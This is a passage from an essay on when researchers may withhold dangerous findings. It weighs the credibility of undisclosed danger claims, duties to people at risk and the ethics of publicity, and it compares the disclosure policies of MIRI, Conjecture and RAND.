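That comes to $8 billion a year, or $100 per person protected. Suppose that in a catastrophe every respirator would save one life. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is one in a thousand, the stockpile costs $100,000 per expected life saved. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it costs $1 million. An official might approve the stockpile at the first price and reject it at the second, but the difference depends entirely on a probability that the advocates won't explain. They could at least argue openly about the rest of the calculation, because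 ordinary epidemics also raise the questions of how well respirators work, how long they last and who should get them.

The post relies on its author's experience and remarks from unnamed colleagues, so it can't show how common these problems are or how much secrecy is to blame for them. It contrasts biosecurity with the lively public debate about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but the two fields differ in many other ways.

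The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, which advises donors, replied to the post that information hazards were only one of many causes of opacity. The grantmaker said their own programme could share much more by overcoming other obstacles, such as the time it takes to write things up, possible effects on relationships with future donors, and concern about public relations. They also suggested openly debating safer subjects, such as how to maintain the international norm against biological weapons.

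This is encouraging, because hiring a writer is easier than making a dangerous fact safe. But it also means outsiders may credit an organisation with withholding dangerous knowledge when it only lacked time to publish. If Ines's institute releases nothing for a year, it should say which parts of its work it is withholding because of danger and which it hasn't written up.

Specialists disagree about how much to share, so a newcomer who defers to "the experts" still has to choose which ones to follow. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of experts' views published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, one expert wanted to limit secrecy to improve problem solving, another wanted to discuss threats more openly, and a third stressed handling information sensitively to support diplomacy.

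### What to conclude from "I know a scenario I cannot share"

Suppose Ines tells the regulator she knows of a way to cause a catastrophe but can't explain it. An official who dismisses the claim may miss a real danger, but taking her word for it gives power to anybody willing to make such a claim.

The official can start by asking how often people make this claim when they are right and how often when they are wrong. Suppose 1,000 researchers each suspect that they have found a catastrophic danger, and 100 of them are right. If half of those 100 tell an official about the danger without giving details, and a fifth of the 900 who are wrong do the same, there will be 50 true claims and 180 false ones. The chance that any one of these 230 claims is true is about 22%.

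As a formula, with *T* for "the danger is real" and *C* for "the researcher makes the claim":

P(*T* | *C*) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.22

The claim raises the official's estimate from 10% to 22%, so it is evidence, but it is still more likely to be false than true. If researchers were as likely to make the claim when they were wrong as when they were right, the estimate would stay at 10%.

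The starting figure may be too generous. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, observes that people who think they have had a dangerous idea rarely search the literature to see whether someone has already found and tested it. A person who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to spend weeks checking whether it is new. Beren adds that most such ideas would be important if true but, like most untested ideas, they are usually false. Because few of these ideas are checked, people come to believe that dangerous discoveries are easier to make than they are.

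Beren is describing personal experience, not a survey. One could also reply that silence about a false idea does very little harm. That is fair if the researcher drops the idea and never mentions it again, but not if she uses it to ask for money or a change in the law. Ines has no excuse for skipping the literature search, since she can do it without telling anybody what she has found.

It also matters how specific the claim is. If Ines says only that someone could misuse her technology to do great harm, the official probably believed that already and has learned almost nothing. If she says that a small team could do it within a year using equipment on sale today, she has made a claim that a reviewer could disprove.

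### What would make the claim more credible

An independent reviewer who reads the eleven pages can tell the official much more than Ines can. The table starts from the 22% and uses invented figures for how often a reviewer would reach each verdict.

| What the official hears next | If the danger is real | If it isn't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent reviewer confirms the danger | 80% | 20% | 53% |
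| Two independent reviewers both confirm it | 64% | 4% | 82% |
| A friend who shares Ines's fears confirms it | 95% | 70% | 27% |
| An independent reviewer rejects it | 20% | 80% | 6% |

The friend's support adds little because he would probably have agreed anyway. The second reviewer also adds little if she trained with the first and makes the same mistakes. For a favourable review to persuade anyone, Ines has to choose a reviewer who might well reject her claim, and she has to let the official hear the result either way. If she could show her pages to ten people and mention only the two who agreed, the official should not treat their agreement as two independent confirmations.

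The official should also find out what the reviewers saw. Readers of the botulinum editorial could reasonably have thought that government experts had read the papers and endorsed the secrecy, when the experts had done neither. "I discussed this with several experts" could mean that three specialists spent a week on the calculations, or that Ines described her worries to them over lunch.

Setting a date for releasing the evidence would help even before anyone read it. Ines could leave a sealed copy with a lawyer, to be opened in ten years or once a safeguard exists. If the prospect of exposure cut the share of mistaken researchers who made the claim from one in five to one in twenty, while half of those who were right still made it, a claim would have about a 53% chance of being true, even without any review. But the promise to release the evidence has to be credible, and Ines may be unable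 to set a date if she doesn't know when the method will be safe to reveal. A sealed copy also doesn't help people who have to act this year.

The official needn't fully believe the claim to act on it, and a claim too weak to justify an expensive safeguard can still justify an expert review. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is 22%, the safeguard's expected benefit is only about $6.5 million, so the official shouldn't pay for it yet. At 53%, the benefit is almost $16 million, so it is worth buying. Before deciding, the official should be willing to pay up to about $1.9 million for the independent review in the table, because the review has about a one in three chance of changing the decision.

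The number of deaths in an undisclosed scenario needs checking as much as its probability does. Even 6% may be enough if the harm is very large and other people have checked its size. But if officials respond to whatever size a researcher asserts, anyone who wants their attention can describe a bigger disaster.

### Motives for secrecy and for publication

Ines could be honest and still misjudge the danger because she stands to gain from secrecy. Secrecy can bring status, as Kantrowitz complained, since a person who hints at terrible knowledge may seem more important than one who publishes a modest paper. It also protects her from criticism, because nobody can find a mistake in pages they haven't read. Her funder might keep paying for research he hasn't seen because he believes it is too important to share with him.

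She may also fear blame. Smith, who described himself as a friend of Arnon's, said that Arnon didn't want people to accuse him of releasing information that could harm the United States. This fear is understandable, and it pushes people towards secrecy because harm from silence is harder to trace.

Keeping material from other laboratories can also give a researcher a lead over them. Keim wrote that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons when public health is at stake. Outsiders have no way of knowing whether Arnon had such reasons.

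Other incentives favour publication. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom grant tenure for work that researchers choose not to publish, and that funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public. Joliot's team published its fission results partly because it feared someone else would get the credit. A scientist with a spectacular result can easily persuade herself that the world needs to know.

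Nobody can therefore assume that people who keep secrets exaggerate danger or that people who publish play it down. Publishing a discovery without its crucial details can serve both motives, since the authors get credit for the finding while nobody else can test it. They may have excellent reasons, but a journal that agrees to this should check that other laboratories will get the material. Hooper and his colleagues expected other laboratories to get it, but for months they didn't.

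The balance of motives may also depend on how good the work is. Ines gives up a famous paper if she hides an argument she is sure is sound, but if she suspects a flaw, she gives up much less and may avoid embarrassment. Researchers with weak arguments therefore have more to gain from keeping them private, which is another reason for outsiders to doubt unchecked claims. Ines could also usefully ask herself whether she would be relieved or disappointed if her colleague proved the method harmless.

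She can't remove these biases by thinking harder, but she can choose a reviewer whose incentives differ from hers. A colleague who would enjoy proving her wrong is better than one who admires her restraint. Before he reads the pages, she should write down how likely she thinks the method is to work and which findings would change her mind, so that she can't later explain away what he finds. If he and a second specialist look hard for a mistake and find none, she has good grounds for her fourth premise. Without such a review, she has a reason to keep the pages private for the few weeks it would take to arrange one, but not for years.

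## What is owed to the people at risk

Even if Ines is right about every harm, the people her method could kill may have a claim to know about it. Her fifth premise is that no such claim outweighs the danger of telling them. A smaller case makes the premise easier to test.

An engineer discovers a flaw in a dam above a valley where 1,000 people live. Anyone who knew about the flaw could bring the dam down with ordinary tools. Announcing it would warn the residents, but it would also show a saboteur where to strike. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the chance of sabotage before the owner repairs the dam is 1% if she stays silent and 5% if she announces the flaw. After an announcement, 900 residents would leave and 100 could not, because they are too ill to move or have nowhere to go.

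| Expected deaths | 900 who can leave | 100 who can't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Public warning | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The warning halves the expected deaths, so by the kind of calculation Ines made earlier, the engineer should give it. But it also raises the risk to each of the 100 from 1% to 5%, and they could complain that she endangered them to help their neighbours. If she stays silent, the 900 could complain that she left them in a danger they could have escaped by leaving. Adding up deaths doesn't answer either complaint. She might answer both by finding ambulances and beds for the 100 before she warns the public.

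If nobody could leave, a warning would raise the expected deaths from 10 to 50 and protect no one. Most people would be similarly unable to escape a worldwide catastrophe. They might still want a warning so that they could settle their affairs or campaign for repairs, but few would accept five times the risk to get it.

The engineer could also tell the dam's owner and the police, who could post guards and lower the water. If that cut the chance of disaster to 0.2%, only two deaths would be expected, and even the 100 would be safer than if she said nothing. Residents can therefore get the protection they are owed without learning about the flaw. But if the owner does nothing for six months, his inaction leaves the residents at risk, and they might have forced him to act if they had known. So when she tells him, she should decide how long she will wait before warning them.

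### Knowing that there is a danger and knowing how to cause it

People who live below an unsafe dam might claim a right to know that it is unsafe, or a right to know how somebody could destroy it. A warning not to sleep in the valley this month satisfies the first claim without revealing the flaw. Sometimes a capable reader could work out the method from the warning. But the arguments for a right to know usually support the first claim much more strongly than the second.

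One argument is that nobody should have to run a serious risk without consenting to it. A couple buying a house below a weak dam can't consent to a danger they have never heard of. To consent, they need to know roughly how large the danger is and what the dam's owner is doing about it, but not which part of the dam is weak.

Consent is harder to apply to a whole valley, because if every resident had a veto, both the warning and silence would be vetoed. Defenders of secrecy therefore sometimes ask what people would have agreed to in advance. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) finds a hint of this idea in the political theorist Dennis Thompson's remark that citizens might well consent to some secret policies if they had the opportunity. Residents who didn't yet know whether they would be able to leave might agree that engineers should tell the owner first and the public a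 month later. They would be less likely to let any engineer keep any flaw secret for as long as she liked. People easily imagine that others would agree with them, so Ines could describe her rule, without the method, to some people outside her field and ask whether they would accept it.

Another argument is that people have a right to protect themselves. That right is a strong reason to tell residents about the danger when they can do something about it, but it gives them a claim to the details only if they need them to protect themselves or others. The specialist who wanted the sequence of the new botulinum toxin had such a claim, because laboratory tests could not identify poisoned patients without it.

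Finally, citizens of a democracy are supposed to control decisions about public dangers. The people who pay for the dam, even those who live far away, can't decide whether to repair it, replace it or move the village unless they know it has a serious problem. They don't all need the details, but somebody they trust needs them to check whether the engineer is right.

The fifth premise is therefore much easier to defend for the nine pages that explain Ines's method than for the fact that her technology is dangerous. To justify withholding that fact from people who could act on it, she has to show that even a general warning would reveal too much.

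### Rights against governments and rights against Ines

Most writing about a right to know concerns governments. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* examines two arguments for such a right. The first is that people need information about their circumstances to run their own lives, and governments hold much of it. In 2013, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgrade organisation's claim to information that Serbia's intelligence agency had refused to release. The second argument is that officials act on behalf of citizens, so citizens are entitled to see what those officials do.

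The article argues that both rights have limits. People disagree about what information they need, so legislators have to decide, and a law that opens some records will exempt others. Citizens also authorise officials to make decisions without approving each one. This authority can cover decisions made out of public view, as long as citizens have set its limits and somebody can hold the officials to account.

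Ines can't use this defence, because nobody has authorised her to classify anything. But the public never appointed her to act on its behalf either, so it can't demand her papers as it might demand a minister's. The argument about running one's own life fits her case better, since people need to know about a danger no matter who discovers it. Still, her duty to them is probably closer to the ordinary duty to warn a stranger who is about to step onto thin ice, which is strong when the warning takes little effort and weaker when it would endanger other people.

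In *Secrets*, Sissela Bok argued that people should have some control over what others know about their personal affairs, but she was much more suspicious of secrecy combined with power over others, and expected those who practised it to justify it. Ines holds no office, but she is withholding knowledge from people whose lives may depend on it, so she owes them a justification even on Bok's relatively tolerant view.

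### Secrecy under a public rule

A secret is hard to justify to people who don't know it exists. Immanuel Kant suggested a way to test secret conduct without revealing it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, the test applies to the maxim, which is the principle on which someone acts, and not to every detail of the action, so it leaves room for some secrets. A principle that passes the test may still be wrong for another reason.

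One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to swallow a small neighbour. It can't announce this plan because other small states would unite against it, and Kant took that as a sign that the plan is unjust. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a police raid on the mafia. If the police announced the date, the criminals would hide, but this doesn't make the raid unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that when publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only if the people who defeated it would be acting at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Mafiosi have no grounds for avoiding arrest comparable to the good grounds small states have for resisting conquest.

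This distinction works well in the dam example. An owner who hides flaws until he has sold the land can't announce that he does this, because buyers would rightly stay away. The engineer can't announce which gate she is repairing either, but only because a saboteur would attack it before she finished.

The result also depends on how generally someone states the principle. Anybody could announce, "I withhold information when releasing it would do net harm," but that would excuse almost any secret. "I am hiding this particular method" is too specific to announce safely. Ines needs a rule between the two, specific enough for a stranger to criticise. For example, her rule might be to withhold any method that a small group could use to kill many people, have two outsiders check it, tell those who can build a defence, and review the decision every year.

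John Rawls wanted the principles of justice that govern a society's main institutions to work as public rules. Everyone should know them, know that others know them, and understand what they require, and people should be able to verify whether others generally comply. Rawls wasn't writing about researchers who withhold findings, but his conditions show why "do no net harm" is a poor public rule, since outsiders can't calculate the net harm. They could more easily check whether two independent reviewers had read every withheld finding.

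Saying that secrecy is necessary does not meet these conditions. Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) describes the British government's refusal to release Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq, claiming that effective Cabinet government required secrecy. The same essay on the Blog of the APA (2026) grants that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but raises the question of whether that makes it legitimate in a democracy. People can't take part in decisions they know nothing about, or hold officials to account for them.

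Thompson argued that secrecy can be legitimate if the policy of secrecy is public. He and Amy Gutmann developed this into a test, which Sagar (2007) discusses in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under this test, a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens should be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review the details after the government has carried it out. For example, a government that wanted secret prisons would have to win approval for having them, even if it never discussed any particular prison.

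Sagar objects that whoever keeps the secret also judges how much harm disclosure would do. Relying on officials for this judgement, he writes, is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even explaining the reasons for a secret can reveal something, so officials also decide how much to explain. American governments refused for decades to publish even general information about the intelligence budget. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that publishing a single total would start a debate about what it included, and that this would soon lead to disclosure of the details.

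Courts or legislative committees can examine secrets on the public's behalf, but they usually depend on information from the officials they oversee. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* suggests including opposition politicians on such committees and opening records once they are no longer sensitive. A private researcher can arrange similar oversight by letting someone independent of her choose the reviewers and inspect her files.

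Under Thompson's principle, Ines may keep the method secret, delay its release, and decline to say which of her projects contains anything dangerous, but she may not also keep her rule secret or use it to hide an embarrassing mistake. Gutmann and Thompson call a secret "shallow" if people know that someone is withholding something and "deep" if they don't. Ines's secret is currently deep, so she fails the test. But if she announced that she had discovered a way to kill millions of people, she would create an attention hazard.

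Government agencies face a similar problem when confirming that a document exists would reveal something dangerous. American law sometimes lets them give a Glomar response, in which they neither confirm nor deny that they have the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this can pass Kant's test if the public has debated the permitted grounds and there are procedural checks. Ines's institute could announce that it sometimes withholds findings, publish its grounds for doing so, and refuse to say whether it is withholding anything now. People could then criticise the rule without learning that her eleven pages exist.

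### Whether the rule itself may be secret

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. He thought ordinary people might misuse a rule with subtle exceptions. A society could safely accept that anyone may remain celibate, he thought, because most people would still want to marry. But if everyone accepted that people may lie when it is useful, the general reluctance to lie would fade.

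Bernard Williams objected to an enlightened few managing everybody else by moral rules that the few don't believe themselves. He called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Luban called Sidgwick's version "conspiratorial utilitarianism", because Sidgwick also wanted to conceal that anyone was doing this.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that if consequences determine whether an act is right, it must sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or recommend in public. Publishing a moral opinion also has consequences, so a consequentialist has no reason to judge it differently from other acts. In an interview reproduced in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer replies to Williams that the colonial attitude is objectionable but not inherent in secret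 morality.

The two sides may disagree less in practice than in theory. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality*, notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances, including that people who defend secret morality become harder to trust. The economist Bryan Caplan accused Singer of telling a "noble lie" by publicly asking people to give less to charity than his theory demands, and cited the paper on secrecy as evidence. Even if Caplan is wrong about Singer, a reader of that paper might reasonably wonder when de Lazari-Radek and Singer mean what they say. An institute that adopted Sidgwick's doctrine would face the same doubt when it needed the public to believe a warning.

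Another problem with secret rules is that the people who bear a burden often know more about it than those who impose it. The engineer might assume that the farmers would rather stay unaware of a small risk than leave their land. If they can't discuss the rule she is following, she may never learn that they would have preferred to move. This objection applies even if she respects them and has no colonial attitude.

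Ines can hide her method without hiding the moral rule she follows, so she doesn't need Sidgwick's argument. Telling people that researchers sometimes withhold methods of mass killing doesn't make those methods easier to find. The best argument for keeping the rule secret is that other researchers might use a public one as an excuse to bury ordinary mistakes. But they could bury mistakes anyway, and outsiders are more likely to catch researchers who do this if everyone knows what the rule allows.

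### Harm that others do and harm that a warning would prevent

Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. If they are right, Ines might have a reason to stay silent even when publishing would save more lives overall.

The engineer's warning doesn't clearly belong to either category. If a saboteur reads it and destroys the dam, he kills people, but the engineer has helped him do it. He is fully responsible for the deaths, but she may be partly responsible too. Whether people should blame her depends on what she could foresee and how much the warning helped him. Publishing a drawing of the weak gate would be much harder to excuse than telling everyone to leave.

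If she says nothing and the saboteur finds the flaw by himself, she has allowed the deaths without contributing to them. That is usually easier to excuse, but not if it was her job to report flaws or if she had told people that the dam was safe. Her silence is also harder to excuse if the dam could collapse in heavy rain, because no murderer would share the blame for that collapse and a warning would not make it more likely.

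Someone who thinks enabling harm is worse than failing to prevent it can give enabled harm extra weight. In the example, the warning prevents nine expected deaths among those who leave and adds four among those who stay. It is still the better choice unless an enabled death counts for more than 2.25 times as much as one the engineer fails to prevent. The extra weight could decide a close case, but it would have to be enormous to justify silence when a warning would save hundreds of people for each one it endangered.

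The residents may not want the engineer to apply any extra weight. Residents who don't know whether they will be able to leave will probably care about their chance of dying, not about whether the engineer would feel responsible. But the 100 do know, and they can reasonably object to a choice that makes them less safe. The engineer has to justify her decision to them as well as to the average resident, which gives her another reason to help them leave first.

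### What scientists owe everyone else

Some scientists have claimed that their profession requires openness. *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011) quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as saying that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is". Oppenheimer thought no one could be a scientist without believing that sharing knowledge with everyone interested is of the highest value. On this view, Ines would have a duty to share her eleven pages with the world.

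In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Thomas Douglas (2014) examines the related view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without judging how others are likely to use their work. He compares them with arms manufacturers and with companies whose household chemicals can be used to make illegal drugs. Most people think these companies should consider misuse even if they don't intend it. Knowledge may be valuable for its own sake, but that value can't always outweigh its effects. If it did, he argues, governments should pay for health care and schools only when they help science.

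He also considers the argument for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. But the bird flu researchers' pause was planned for 60 days and lasted a year, although any of them could have resumed work earlier. A delay that long might give a government time to write new rules or prepare a defence. Even a scientist whose own work makes little difference may have a reason not to join a group that collectively does serious harm, just as some people reduce their carbon emissions although one person's emissions hardly matter.

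Douglas finds another defence more promising. Just as a lawyer can fight for her client and leave justice to the court, scientists might concentrate on finding the truth and leave regulators to assess how others could misuse it. This would avoid duplicated work, and security specialists would probably judge the risks better than most biologists. But the defence fails if regulators don't make that assessment. Research ethics committees usually consider how scientists treat the people they study, not what someone might do with the results. Ines can't leave the decision to regulators because no office exists to make it.

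The philosopher Heather Douglas reaches a similar conclusion from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent, which becoming a scientist doesn't cancel. In her view, scientists could hand over responsibility for foreseeable harm only by also giving up much of their freedom to run their own research. If they want to keep that freedom, they must accept responsibility for considering the consequences.

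Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid analyse the dual-use dilemma, which arises when the same research can be used for good or harm. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes their definition, which describes it as a dilemma for the researcher "because of the potential actions of others". They also treat it as a dilemma for governments, which must protect people's health and security. They compare arrangements ranging from leaving scientists alone to putting the state in charge. If they are right to look to institutions for an answer, Ines has a duty to find or help create a suitable reviewer, as well as to make the best decision she can by herself.

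Philip Kitcher asks what research well-informed people would choose if they represented everyone's interests and took each other's needs seriously. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that scientists may have a duty to avoid some studies of supposed racial or sexual differences, because prejudice would distort how people received the evidence and make disadvantaged groups worse off. But he opposes an official ban, partly because people would suspect the authorities of hiding an uncomfortable truth. His argument is about whether to do research, and Ines has already done hers, but it still suggests that she should ask who would suffer most if she were wrong, since the people least able to escape a disaster are unlikely to be among the experts she consults.

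These writers disagree about who should decide, but they all give Ines reason to consider both misuse and the people a warning could help. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* adds that scientists should consider whether another approach could achieve similar benefits with less risk. Ines can no longer choose different research, but she can still look for a safer way to warn people.

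### When someone asks directly

A couple about to rent a house below the dam ask the engineer whether it is safe to live there. If she says yes, she not only fails to protect them but may lead them to move into the valley. She would also deceive them if she replied that the dam had passed its last inspection, even if that were true.

She doesn't have to tell them about the weak gate. She could say, "I wouldn't move there this month," which gives them the warning they need and tells a saboteur little about how to attack the dam. If even that would reveal too much, she can refuse to answer. A refusal reveals the problem if she normally answers such questions, so she should refuse to discuss the dam's safety even in years when nothing is wrong. This may irritate the couple, but they will know that she hasn't reassured them and can ask someone else or rent another house.

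The argument for withholding details of the flaw is that they would help a saboteur. She can keep them from him without giving the couple a false assurance, so the argument doesn't justify lying to them. A lie would also take away any caution the couple might otherwise have shown.

A policy of lying is also much harder to make public than a policy of withholding. Residents can know that engineers keep some details secret and still believe what engineers tell them. If they knew that engineers called unsafe dams safe whenever it seemed useful, they would have no reason to believe any reassurance and might doubt a real warning too. Sidgwick saw this problem and proposed hiding the fact that lying was sometimes permitted.

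Kant's test doesn't rule out every deception, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of courts that aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then accept their decisions more readily. The courts couldn't announce this without defeating their purpose, but they might be able to announce a more general principle, that institutions may pursue one legitimate goal while letting people believe they are pursuing another. The stronger reason not to lie to the couple is that they would be risking their lives on information the engineer knew to be false.

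If the saboteur asks her where the dam is weak, most people would allow her to lie to him, as they would allow her to lock the gate. In an emergency, she might also have to lie to a resident, perhaps because the saboteur is listening and would understand what a refusal meant. She would then need to show that neither a refusal nor a vague answer would have worked, and she should get the resident out of the valley and tell him the truth as soon as she can.

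Ines isn't in an emergency of this kind. When her funder asks in the spring whether she has found anything dangerous, she can say that she doesn't answer that question about any of her projects. If she tells him about this rule now, he is more likely to accept that answer and to infer less from it.

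## How research groups decide what to disclose

Ines's institute has no written procedure for dangerous findings, so the decision about her eleven pages is hers alone. A procedure would improve on this if it were public, required more than one person to make the decision, let someone independent see the material, and made the group reconsider each secret at some point. Three research organisations have published enough about their rules for outsiders to check them against these requirements.

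### MIRI's policy of silence by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that works on AI alignment. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. He called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default".

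Soares's reasoning was partly about danger. MIRI wanted to understand how to aim a very powerful AI system at a chosen task, and he couldn't predict whether that understanding would also help people build such systems sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might help people build dangerous systems sooner. It can take a long time to learn where an idea leads, so Soares favoured delays before publishing, possibly very long ones.

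His other reasons have little to do with danger. He thought half-finished ideas would be little use to outsiders, who could wait for a clear version, and that the institute would work faster if it spent less time explaining itself. So the fact that MIRI has published nothing on a subject doesn't show that the subject is dangerous.

Soares also described a drawback of openness that the earlier arithmetic left out. Researchers who expected to publish their ideas avoided whole lines of thought in case they led somewhere harmful. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported thinking more freely. This is plausible, but the evidence is self-reported, and a few days away from ordinary work might have helped anyway.

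He expected these benefits to come with serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. He also accepted that the longer MIRI kept a result private, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely it was that someone else would duplicate the work.

The policy prevents a researcher from publishing on impulse, but because silence is the default, a finding can stay secret for years without anybody deciding that it should. The announcement names no outside reviewer and sets no date for revisiting old results. It does make the rule public, although Soares wrote that he was only describing his thinking about the decision, not giving an argument that should persuade any rational person.

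As he predicted, donors have trouble telling whether an institute that publishes little has important secrets, has failed to produce anything, or is fooling itself. They can judge it by its published work, but then its secret work doesn't help it raise money. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations, and hoped for concrete answers.

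### Secrets between colleagues

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account describes its secrecy before the 2018 announcement. Taylor (2021) writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She says the institute told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

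She also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that discussing this openly would make it arrive sooner. This made the secrecy hard to criticise, since a critic would have had to discuss the subjects it covered.

Soares remembered the rule about questions differently. He recalled that researchers themselves had wanted some closed projects and kept debating what was private, so he told them to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor replied that she had heard leadership announce the rule at a meeting, had complained about it, and thought the institute might have changed it afterwards. Both were relying on memories from several years earlier, which aren't enough to establish who was right.

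Others in the discussion disagreed about whether such a rule would be reasonable. Some had done classified work, where colleagues often can't discuss their projects with each other, and argued that this limits the damage when one person is careless or dishonest. A critic answered that MIRI's hopes rested on its researchers' thinking, which suffers if they need an executive's permission to talk. Taylor argued more narrowly that letting people say they had a secret project, without saying what it was, would have given away almost nothing, which seems logically right to me.

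The benefit Soares described at the retreats came from sharing ideas freely inside a closed group, and barriers between colleagues remove it. A policy can therefore make researchers freer or more inhibited, depending on whether it restricts sharing outside the group or within it.

Taylor connects this atmosphere with a severe mental breakdown she had in 2017, after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post might help destroy the world. She also describes breakdowns among others in the same social circle. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that most of these people, and perhaps all, had been involved with separate groups that had encouraged drug use and distrust of MIRI, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. By the time Taylor (2021) answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*, readers' votes had moved strongly to his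 side, but those votes don't establish what made anyone ill. A policy should still plan for the strain of keeping frightening secrets.

MIRI later became much more public. In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, Rob Bensinger passed on praise from Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a post setting out OpenAI's alignment plan. They disagreed with the plan but urged two other AI companies to publish theirs. By 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research, and in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

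MIRI can make its public case without abandoning its rule about results, because the case rests on general arguments about AI that reveal no technical findings. Ines could do the same only if a general warning about her technology revealed nothing sensitive.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture is a small company that works on AI alignment. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers findings that might speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The policy excludes information that would only embarrass the company, but it covers whether Conjecture is using or considering a published technique for training AI faster, since disclosing this could draw attention to the technique.

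Every project at the company is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. The company may share a private project with particular groups, such as another alignment organisation, and may tell anyone about a public one. Each secret or private project has a document that lists who has access and which parts they may discuss more widely.

The company restricts access even among its own staff because every extra person adds to the chance of a leak. It calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will.

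Conjecture groups its secrets by project because people can remember a few large secrets more easily than a hundred small ones. Somebody who knows that a whole project is secret doesn't have to remember which of its ideas she may discuss. Conjecture accepts that this makes some harmless ideas secret too. Those ideas could lose much of their value, since the company also believes that nearly all ideas are valuable only because they help other people think.

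The head of the company, Connor Leahy, acts as coordinator and has access to everything. He and each project's leader choose the project's secrecy level together. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal.

Making a project less secret is much harder. Every member and the coordinator must agree to move it from secret to private. Making it public requires agreement from every member again, and from a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Like the rule requiring five signatures, this lets the most pessimistic person decide. Conjecture chose this bias toward secrecy deliberately, because it thinks a leak could be catastrophic.

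The outside vote is the best part of the policy, but Conjecture was still approaching candidates when it published the rules. The four it named all worked on AI alignment, so they might have caught a technical mistake but were less likely to question the company's basic fears. The policy also requires their approval only for publication, so nobody outside the company has to check a project that remains secret.

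Leahy also has considerable power over individuals. The company dismisses anyone who intentionally breaks the policy, and he decides whether a breach was intentional. He has to explain his decision to the people who share the secret. If he is the suspect, the next person in line decides. The company may also ask outsiders to review such a case.

The whole company is supposed to discuss the policy every quarter, when project leaders also update their access lists. The discussion could reveal that a rule is confusing, but nobody at these meetings has to justify keeping a particular project secret.

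Conjecture tries to avoid some of the problems Taylor described. Employees may say that they have a secret project, and if somebody asks about it directly, they should admit that a policy prevents them from answering. The company says that access to a secret is no sign of status, and two employees volunteered as confidants for colleagues under strain. But it informally advises employees to change the subject in most cases so that nobody suspects a secret, which makes its commitment to honesty depend on how directly somebody asks.

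Conjecture published its policy partly so that people could shame it for breaking the rules. This works only if they know which rules still apply. The public version dates from July 2022 and records none of the promised reviews, so it doesn't show whether the company still follows the policy.

### RAND's forms and risk matrix

The Meselson Center, part of the research organisation RAND, studies biological threats. Atanda and colleagues designed their framework for desk research there and warn that the framework would probably not be enough for a laboratory. The project leader fills in two forms, one with ten questions and one with sixteen, and fills in both again when the work is finished.

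In a hypothetical example, a team wants to measure how quickly a country's clinics report unusual illnesses. It plans to publish a national average and some advice, but it may also end up with a ranking that shows which districts are slowest.

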